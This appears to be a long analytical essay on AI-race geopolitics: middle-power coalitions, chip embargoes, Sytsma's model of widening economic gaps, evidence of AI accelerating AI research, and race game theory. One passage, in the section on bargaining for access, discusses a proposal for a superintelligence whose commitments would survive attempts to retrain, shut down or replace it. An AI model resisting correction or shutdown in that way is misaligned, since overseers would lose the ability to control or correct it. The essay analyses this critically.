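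Output and population are also poor measures of influence over AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are crucial to the supply of advanced chips, but together they produce less than 4% of world output, and the pact could take effect without any of them. MIRI, which has proposed its own agreement to halt superintelligence, argues that a coalition does not need worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers control only part of this, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and run the largest cloud services.

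Amadori and colleagues hope that a growing coalition would eventually persuade the superpowers to join. Each superpower could badly damage the other by joining first, and the last holdout would be isolated. The racing game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use can illustrate this if one treats its payoffs as amounts, not just a ranking. Suppose the middle powers can impose a loss of 0.5 on any superpower that races, and a superpower that joins them can impose a further loss of 1 on the other if it stays out.

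| | Second superpower joins | Second superpower races |
|---|---|---|
| **First superpower joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **First superpower races** | 2.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Both superpowers joining is now an equilibrium, because one that left to race alone would get 2.5 instead of 3. Both racing is also still an equilibrium, because one that joined alone would get 0 instead of 1.5. But if one superpower joined in a way it could not easily reverse, the other would do better by joining too. Foreseeing this would give the first a reason to join. The middle powers could not produce this result with their own penalty, which would only reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.5, still more than the 3 from joining.

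A superpower is harder to deter if it thinks it is close to a decisive strategic advantage. If racing alone were worth 10 to it, the combined penalty would have to exceed 7. Amadori and colleagues accept that even complete isolation might not stop a government that expected to win everything within a few years. They therefore want the pact in place well before AI automates its own development.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to constrain the superpowers, but doubts that any government would accept it. Leicht argues that members would risk everything, could not back out gradually, and would gain a lot by defecting. They would also be threatening an ally, the United States, for a global goal while their leaders increasingly focus on national interests. Amadori and colleagues would answer that survival and sovereignty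 are national interests. The pact therefore needs governments that already believe superintelligence threatens both.

### Bargaining for access

Davidson's plan for middle powers, which Forethought published in 2026, would allow the American AI programme to continue. The United States needs help from democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay ahead of China. In return for that help, Davidson wants them to insist on access to the best American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

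Middle powers need an alternative partner for this demand to be effective. Davidson thinks China is the only plausible one, and that they should therefore be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States shuts them out. In the example with strengths of 45, 30 and 25, C could support either A or B, and B and C together would outweigh A. Davidson admits that politicians would not currently consider such a threat.

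The threat is also hard to believe. Taiwan relies on American support against China, which claims the island as its own territory, so strengthening China would endanger Taiwan. Even for the Netherlands, carrying out the threat might only replace an American leader with a Chinese one. Davidson's plan also conflicts with the pact, whose members would refuse to supply any superpower that stayed out, so a country that had signed could not threaten to offer its chips to China.

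Davidson suggests several ways to make a cut-off more costly for American companies. Middle powers could host their data centres, buy shares in them and become large customers. Much later, once governments understood what was at stake, allies could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The switches are meant for the point when the United States has superintelligence and no longer needs its allies' chips. They would work only if the United States couldn't disable them or secretly move its AI elsewhere.

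In the plan's second stage, the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse to help dominate other countries. Delaney suggested a similar promise as a way to avoid preventive war. Davidson thinks the United States might lose little by agreeing, since it could still become as rich as it liked and other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres. It could outgrow the middle powers economically but could not take away their independence.

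He also explains why the United States might refuse. A binding promise would have to survive any later attempt to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on, so the American government would in effect have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. This would be very hard for other countries to verify, because they would need to know who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to overrule it. Davidson thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, and wants middle powers to start pressing now for published rules on how government AI behaves. Such rules would be useful, but the government could change them until the transfer was complete.

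### Building another frontier model

The middle powers would not need to bargain for access if they had their own frontier model. In 2026 Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. His ideal group is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. The average annual cost of $125 billion would be about 0.4% of their combined output. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues had also proposed a joint programme in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

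Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project that started two years late would cost about $900 billion. It would need around 3 million of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, and American coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) to do much of the early work. The United States could withhold both. It could also raise tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, and losing that intelligence would be especially hard for European governments because of the war in Ukraine.

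To prevent this, the group would have to threaten to hold back its own supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. So the project needs the same kind of leverage as the other two plans, at least at first. Leicht thinks the project is the only sure protection against losing access to frontier AI, but that it probably won't happen. He can't see any finance ministry borrowing its share of the money for a project with no clear way to earn it back. Davidson doesn't recommend the attempt, because he thinks the middle powers would struggle to catch up.

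Leicht would rather have middle powers make themselves useful to the American AI industry. They could host data centres in exchange for access, and keep control of the factories and laboratories that turn AI-generated ideas into products. He advises them to sign contracts with AI companies instead of treaties with the American government, because the companies would then lobby against any cut-off that endangered their investments.

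### Siding with the leader

A middle power could also support one superpower and hope for good treatment after it wins. Amadori and colleagues call this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the chosen superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence. If a country estimated the chances of these four outcomes at 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, the wager would have about a 22% chance of success.

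This makes the wager look worse than it is, because a neutral country would also suffer from a major war or a loss of control of AI. An alliance is worthwhile if the prospect of better treatment by the winner outweighs the risk of backing the loser. But an alliance may also help the winner become dominant. If C sells its machines to A in return for protection, A becomes more likely to reach the point where it no longer needs C.

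The United Arab Emirates is a more favourable example, described in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). It gave up hope of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. It used its money, energy and location to obtain investment and access to advanced models. Chatham House describes it as a valued partner rather than a vassal.

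The example shows that an ally can get good terms while the leader still needs something the ally has, but it is less useful as a guide to what happens later. SDA Bocconi's *AI geopolitics* recounts that the American government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Access soon returned, but the incident showed how quickly a government could take away a model that people in other countries relied on.

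### How much time the supply chain can buy

All these plans depend to some extent on what the United States cannot yet make. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but expects superpowers to replace their supplies within a few years. The delay might be enough to restrain the leader if it came early.

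Suppose a coalition cuts off the leader's supply of new chips. The leader keeps the chips it has, but without the embargo its computing power would have doubled every nine months, the current global rate. The effect depends on how long the embargo has lasted by the time the leader could have become dominant.

| Length of embargo | A's computing power, compared with no embargo |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% |
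| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 16% |

An embargo that began three months beforehand would deprive A of only about a fifth of its computing power, and better algorithms might make up for that. An embargo that began two years beforehand would deprive A of more than four fifths. In practice the effect would be smaller, because A could stockpile chips or make some at home.

The effect also depends on what the coalition withholds. If Taiwan stopped exporting finished chips, A would feel it almost at once. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's chip-printing machines, factories that already had them could continue making chips until they needed spare parts or repairs. An embargo on machines would mainly stop A from building more factories, so the coalition would have to impose it much earlier.

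A threat made early enough to be useful would also give A more time to prepare. Once C had threatened an embargo, A would have a strong reason to build its own machines, and C would lose leverage as A succeeded. Davidson and Leicht expect middle powers to lose more influence the longer they wait. Leicht adds that governments are slow to recognise the problem, so they may sell their factories to American investors before realising how valuable the factories are.

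Using this leverage would also be very expensive for the suppliers. Leicht calls it "economically suicidal", although he thinks governments might do it anyway if the next few years went badly enough. Brooks and Wohlforth call the underlying difficulty asymmetric interdependence, meaning that other countries depend more on the American economy than it depends on them. In chips, each side depends on the other. ASML buys essential parts for its most advanced machines from the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. A leader cut off by its suppliers could therefore seriously harm them in return.

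### Buying off members

A could also break up a coalition by making each member a separate offer. Suppose a member would lose 200 if A came to dominate it. The member loses 10 by staying in the embargo, and A offers it 20 to leave. It would therefore gain 30 by leaving, so it should stay only if its departure would raise the chance of domination by more than 15 percentage points. The Netherlands might believe that its departure would make that much difference, but a country that sold A nothing important would not.

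If A needed machines, finished chips and memory chips, it would have to win over the suppliers of all three, which would make an embargo harder to break. But each supplier might accept A's offer because it expected the other two to hold out. Amadori and colleagues suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. For the member in this example, the penalty would have to be close to 30 if its departure made little difference to A's prospects. The remaining members would also have to be willing to lose trade with a former partner to impose it.

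The commitment problem also weakens A's offers. Money, or a data centre on C's territory, has some value as soon as C receives it, but access to A's future AI is only a promise. A far-sighted C would therefore demand most of its compensation in advance. A could give up a lot if it expected to dominate the world afterwards, but if it gave C enough factories or computing power, C might be able to resist it.

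The United States could also offer one country better access to AI and threaten another with tariffs, leaving each to wonder whether its partners had already made a deal. Acting together protects members of the pact only if they trust one another to keep doing so. The countries with the most valuable supplies are also among those most exposed to American pressure, so the United States could target them first.

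### If the leader accepts the losses

If a superpower continued its AI research despite an embargo, the signatories of the pact could claim their right of self-defence and attack, which would expose them to retaliation. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* doubts that they could use them to enforce limits on AI research, because their red lines would be vague and they could not carry out a nuclear threat in small steps.

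Allies could still use Davidson's kill switches to stop the United States, provided it had agreed to them earlier and they still worked. Without them, the middle powers could turn to China, but new chip supplies might take too long to help China catch up. A country that had made the Vassal's Wager could resist only if it had kept some leverage of its own.

An allied frontier model would be the hardest asset for A to take away, because its owners could keep using it after A cut off access and trade. But it would be much less useful if they could no longer get chips. Their AI would be as good as A's on the day trade stopped, but they would then have to keep up using only the supplies they could make themselves.

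## Does the gap between leader and follower grow or close?

A follower that obtains a frontier model still has to keep up afterwards. How hard that is depends on whether a lead in AI tends to shrink or compound. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models both possibilities and works out the conditions for each.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead in which the follower can no longer restore the balance. This depends more on whether the gap is growing or closing than on its size. A leader could be twice as rich as the follower and lack a decisive economic advantage because the gap was closing, or have one while only slightly ahead. The definition also concerns resources, not intentions, so a leader with this advantage might never try to dominate anyone.

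### Three gaps and how they feed each other

Sytsma follows one leader and one follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the gap in technology, meaning how much each worker can produce, whether the worker is a person or an AI
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy uses
- h, the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

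Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so deploying more AI is like adding workers. Suppose A has three AI workers for every person, B has one, and each AI worker produces as much as a person. A then has four workers' worth of labour per person and B has two, which is a deployment gap of 0.69. If investors quickly add ordinary capital wherever it is most productive, the gap in income per person, y, is x + z. If they add it slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

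Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, which is when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware lead allows. The technology equation uses the smaller of z and h because a leader learns only from AI that it runs.

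| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves from wider use | 0 to 1 |
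| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Copying affects the model mainly through λx. If λx is −0.14, diffusion and the follower's own research would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the technology gap grows by itself.

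### When the gap closes

Once the head start has faded and if hardware is plentiful, the gap closes when two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The product λxλz represents the forces that shrink the two gaps, and βρ represents the feedback loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use.

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04, and both gaps start at 0.2, which makes the leader's income per person about 49% higher than the follower's. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the gap closes. In the first year, erosion takes 0.04 off each gap and the loop adds 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so the gap widens. Erosion still takes off 0.04, but the loop adds 0.06. Copying is equally fast in both examples, but after 20 years the leader's income per person is about 6% higher than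 the follower's in the first and about 19 times the follower's in the second.

A positive λx widens the gap even without the loop. λz is always negative in Sytsma's ranges, so a positive λx makes the product λxλz negative, and βρ, which can't be lower than zero, must exceed it. But the gap may widen slowly. If λx is 0.01 and the loop is very weak, the technology gap grows by about 1% a year, and the follower might not notice for decades.

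Scarce hardware changes the second example because the leader can no longer deploy AI as fast as its technology would allow. The loop then has to run through income and investment, and the gap closes when λx + λh + μ is below zero and λx(λh + μ) exceeds βμ. Suppose λx is still −0.2, β is still 0.3, and λh is also −0.2. If μ is 0.05, λx(λh + μ) is 0.03 and βμ is 0.015, so the gap closes. If the leader invests more of its extra income and μ is 0.1, the two values are 0.02 and 0.03, so the gap widens. A chip shortage can therefore hold the leader back, or it can protect the lead if only the leader can afford to overcome it.

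### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the table. He based the range for λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he allowed everything from 0 to 1.

The gap tended to close in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These are the results when capital adjusts quickly:

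| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but hardly affected whether the gap closed, because that depends on the feedbacks. In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but a follower would have plenty of time to respond to a gap of that size.

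A hundredfold gap is a different matter. To open one in 20 years from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent a tenth of its output on AI hardware, its annual spending would equal everything the follower produced in ten years. (This compares income per person. If the follower had four times as many people, the leader's total output would be 25 times as large.)

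Self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it through the loop between use and improvement alone, because a leader that deploys AI fast enough usually runs short of hardware. In a short essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The quickest cases took about three years.

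### What a follower gains by acting early

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure together, which slows both the leader's research and its deployment. "Ecosystem containment" is narrower and uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The next table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy averted within the 20 years.

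| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does so badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumes that even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. A λx of 0.25 would fall only to 0.19, and the technology gap would keep growing by itself. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3, perhaps by cutting the leader off from nearly all new chips, could produce very different results.

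On the same numbers, denial gains the follower more time if it acts early. Suppose for simplicity that the logarithm of the income ratio grows exponentially, at a rate of 0.25 a year without denial and 0.19 with it. A leader that is already five times richer would take 4.2 years to become 100 times richer without denial and 5.5 years with it, a delay of 1.3 years. If the follower acted when the leader was only twice as rich, the times would be 7.6 and 10 years, a delay of 2.4 years. In Sytsma's simulations with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial averted about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when the follower acted early, more than twice the share it averted when the follower acted at a fivefold gap.

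He concludes that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. This is a fair summary of the self-reinforcing cases, but it fits the others less well. Strong denial at a fivefold gap already averts 92.8% of those other cases, so a weaker policy could do little better by starting sooner. That percentage rests on only about 80 runs, and some of the followers classed as successes were still more than 50 times poorer than the leader at the end of the simulation, which can hardly count as neutralising the lead.

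Real followers would have more reasons to wait than those in Sytsma's model, where denial has no downside for the follower and the leader never retaliates. Sytsma also tests denial only on gaps that he knows would have reached 100-fold. A real follower that acted at a twofold gap might start a conflict over a lead that would have faded anyway. It would also struggle to tell how large the gap was. American income per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a follower would have to work out how much of any change was due to AI.

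Most followers couldn't carry out full-stack denial. C could withhold its machines from A, but B and D have much less that A needs. Sytsma's model has only two blocs and no alliances, and it treats the follower as one economy from the start. It therefore can't show what would happen if B, C and D acted together, or if C's embargo hurt B as much as it hurt A. Acting together could matter, since rivals in Davidson's growth formula did far better as a single bloc than separately.

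### Why the shares are not probabilities

The percentages are shares of simulated runs and depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a hundredfold gap has a roughly even chance of happening. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and technology is self-reinforcing when λx is above zero. Five eighths of the range is above zero, so he assumed self-reinforcing technology in about 62.5% of runs.

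The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap depends heavily on how likely AI technology is to be self-reinforcing (a positive λx). About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or about 78%, reached that gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. The share across all runs was 51%, but it would be about 20% if the chance of self-reinforcing technology were only one in five.

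Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates of how far automation might speed up progress in AI software. He took a fourfold speed-up, assumed that only the leader had it, that half of software progress mattered to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would never spread to the follower:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth in the natural logarithm of software efficiency. The 0.25 represents how much diffusion fails to undo, and it is the weakest part of this calculation because people disagree about it most. The formula gives the amount by which the gap would grow in a year, whereas λx is that amount divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only if the gap is 1, which means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

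The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Even when λx and λz are as negative as Sytsma allows, their product is only 0.108, while βρ averages 0.25. With plentiful hardware, the gap would therefore widen in most runs even if λx were never positive. Scarce hardware prevents the gap from widening in many of these runs, because the loop then depends on μ, which never exceeds 0.1.

Sytsma also assumes that the feedbacks stay equally strong however far behind the follower falls, so a widening gap never stops widening. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the leader would end up with a very large but finite lead. He further assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control. In an appendix, he drops the assumption that AI can fully replace human workers and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, though extra AI labour then adds less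 to output.

The simulations are more useful for showing what the outcome depends on, which is above all the sign of λx.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

λx can be positive only if better AI makes AI research faster. The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

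Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that part of this progress comes from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so software must improve two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour increases, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's best guess is about ten times as much, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

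Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. From public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos and the underlying rate didn't change.

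Other companies' figures are more mixed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. In its earlier *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

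Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But a month later, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

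AI still does worst at the parts of research that call for judgement or new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful.

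Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

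Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. He divides the process into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings convinced him that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. They also count against the view that extra labour would not help at all if computing power were fixed. But he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and that the evidence "could go either way".

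### What would settle the question

All these estimates compare a leading company with its own past, but λx also depends on the follower. If AI doubles A's pace of research and B has AI nearly as good, B's pace will nearly double too. To apply METR's findings to Sytsma's formula, one could replace his fourfold speed-up with 2.5, the middle of Cotra's range. The result is about 0.26, well above zero. But the formula assumes that the follower's research has not sped up and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress never leaks.

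Google's position is a rough check on whether Anthropic has sped up. If Anthropic had advanced at twice its old pace for a year while Google's pace stayed the same, Google should have fallen well behind. Yet Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, and that its newest model tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Google credited that model's score to more computing power and organisational investment, so a follower with enough money may be able to keep up with a faster rival. But another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was slightly ahead of Google's at the time. Claude Fable 5.2 widened Anthropic's lead over Google in November, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead.

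The same uncertainty affects METR's figures. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The 2026 evidence therefore makes self-reinforcing technology more likely than it seemed a year earlier, but it doesn't yet show that the gap is growing. The measured lags of open-weight and Chinese models have not clearly lengthened. But if the leader's pace has doubled, the same lag in time now means twice as large a gap in capability.

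Estimating λx directly would require knowing how much a lead speeds up the leader's research and how fast followers copy. A company could measure the speed-up by giving similar teams the same research problems and computing power, with some teams using its newest model and others using one as good as a follower's. Suppose company A leads company B by three months of progress at the old pace. A's teams work at 2 times the old pace with A's model and 1.8 times with B's. If B has equal staff and computing power, A gains 0.2 years of old-pace progress on B in a year, which is 80% of its present lead.

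Whether the gap grows or closes then depends on how fast B can copy A. If B can copy the equivalent of A's whole present lead in a year, λx is about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the gap closes. If it can copy only half of that, λx is about 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the gap grows. The best way to measure copying would be to run the same private tests on the leader's and the followers' unreleased models every few months, and record how much computing power each developer used. Both measurements would need repeating because a month's lead becomes more valuable as AI takes over more of the research.

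These tests would still leave out β and μ, the feedbacks from use and from income. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each side deploys AI, how much its models learn from use, and how much of its income it puts into hardware. Companies and governments already publish some figures on spending and deployment, but few on how much models learn from use.

The followers' figures would be the hardest to get. METR worked inside one American company, and a fair comparison would need similar access to its rivals, including the leading Chinese developers. Developers also have a reason to refuse, because publishing the evidence might help to close the gap. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

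## Do competitors who are behind keep racing or give up?

Real followers can spend more to catch up, carry on as before or stop, but Sytsma's model leaves out this choice. If B gave up, A could keep its lead with less effort, and only C and D would be left to restrain A. In the 1980s, economists studied the same choice in patent races, where several firms pay for research but only the first to make the discovery gets the patent.

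### Why a small lead can be enough

Suppose A is three steps from finishing a new AI system and B is four steps away. They take turns, and B goes first. On its turn, each can take one step at a cost of 2 or two steps at a cost of 6. The first to finish gets a prize worth 9 and the other gets nothing. Each can see the other's progress. We can work out what they will do by reasoning backwards from the end of the race.

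1. Whoever has one or two steps left on its turn can finish at once. This costs at most 6 and wins 9, so it is worth doing.
2. Whoever has three or more steps left on its turn has lost if its rival has only one or two left. It can't finish this turn, and the rival can finish on the next, so it should stop spending.
3. If both have three steps left, the one whose turn it is wins. It takes one step, and its rival gives up for the reason in step 2. The winner then takes its last two steps one at a time, spending 6 in total and gaining 3.
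4. B starts with four steps left to A's three. If B takes one step, both have three left on A's turn, and A wins. If B takes two, A gives up, but B has spent 6 and needs another 4 to finish. That makes 10, for a prize of 9. B therefore gives up before it starts.

A then spends 6 on three single steps, the same as it would have spent with no rival. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

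A larger prize would change the result. If the prize were worth 12, B would take two steps at once, A would give up, and B would finish at the cheaper pace for a gain of 2. But if A moved first, B would lose however large the prize was, since A would be within two steps of the finish before B could move. Harris and Vickers conclude that the winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they make progress.

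The chance of a lucky win doesn't always keep a follower in the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms, one of which starts research slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of making a discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but not if both carry on until one succeeds. The later firm drops out immediately, even though it could still win by luck.

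The earlier firm always has the better odds, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. From then on, the later firm could expect only losses and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one quits at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small lead. It requires a prize too small for both firms to expect a profit from racing to the end. With a larger prize, neither would quit.

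### How a follower can overtake

A follower has more reason to keep racing if it might become the favourite, which can happen when a race has several stages. Suppose A and B must discover a new training method and then build a system with it. Each stage takes an average of two more years, however long a project has already been working on it. Research costs 22 a year, and the finished system is worth 100 to whoever builds it first.

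- A project that is alone in the second stage expects to spend 44 and receive 100, so its position is worth 56.
- If both are in the second stage, one of them finishes after a year on average. Each spends 22 for an even chance of 100, so each position is worth 28.
- If A has the method and B doesn't, a year passes on average before either A finishes or B finds the method. B would spend 22 for an even chance of a position worth 28. It would lose 8 on average, so it quits.
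- If neither has the method, each spends 22 for an even chance of a position worth 56. Each gains 6 on average, so both race.

B therefore keeps searching until either A or B finds the method, even if B's search would take two and a half years on average and A's would take two. So a lead in today's AI would discourage followers less if they expected the next big gain to come from a new idea rather than from more chips.

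Hidden progress can also help the follower. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm sees its rival's research only after a delay, so the follower can work faster and get in front before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, a tiny lead becomes decisive again. With either stages or delays, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower quits once the gap is large enough.

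In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. As the gap widens, the follower therefore gradually reduces its effort, and so does the leader. If B fell far behind, A would have less reason to hurry, which might delay the point at which its lead became decisive. A firm that only wants a patent can relax in this way, but a government that wanted to dominate its rivals might not.

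### Taking risks to catch up

In a patent race, a follower that hurries risks only its own money, but in models of AI races, haste can also cause a disaster for everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the greatest chance of disaster. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely and win.

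Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e, called enmity, is between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore bad, but a disaster is worse. In one example e is 0.3, and a hasty attempt has a 50% chance of ending the race in either victory or disaster. If B would otherwise be certain to lose, the attempt halves its chance of losing, which is worth 0.15. B should therefore gamble if the chance of disaster is below 15%. In the full model, where A might cause a disaster and B might catch up by waiting, the limit is about 17%. By the simpler calculation, doubling e to 0.6 would double the limit to 30%.

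A follower holds back if it doesn't greatly fear losing, or if it is so far behind that even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A follower is dangerous when it fears losing and has a fair chance of winning. Such a follower would be safer if it caught up, because it could then deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better. The leader may also take more risks, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

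Stafford and colleagues observe that other countries could reduce this danger by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They caution that reducing enmity may be better. For rivals worried about domination, the two kinds of help have opposite effects, because helping the follower closes the gap while helping the leader creates the lead they fear.

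### What followers know about the leader

Whether B gives up also depends on whether it knows how far behind it is. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety reduces performance by the same amount, and the team with the higher performance always wins.

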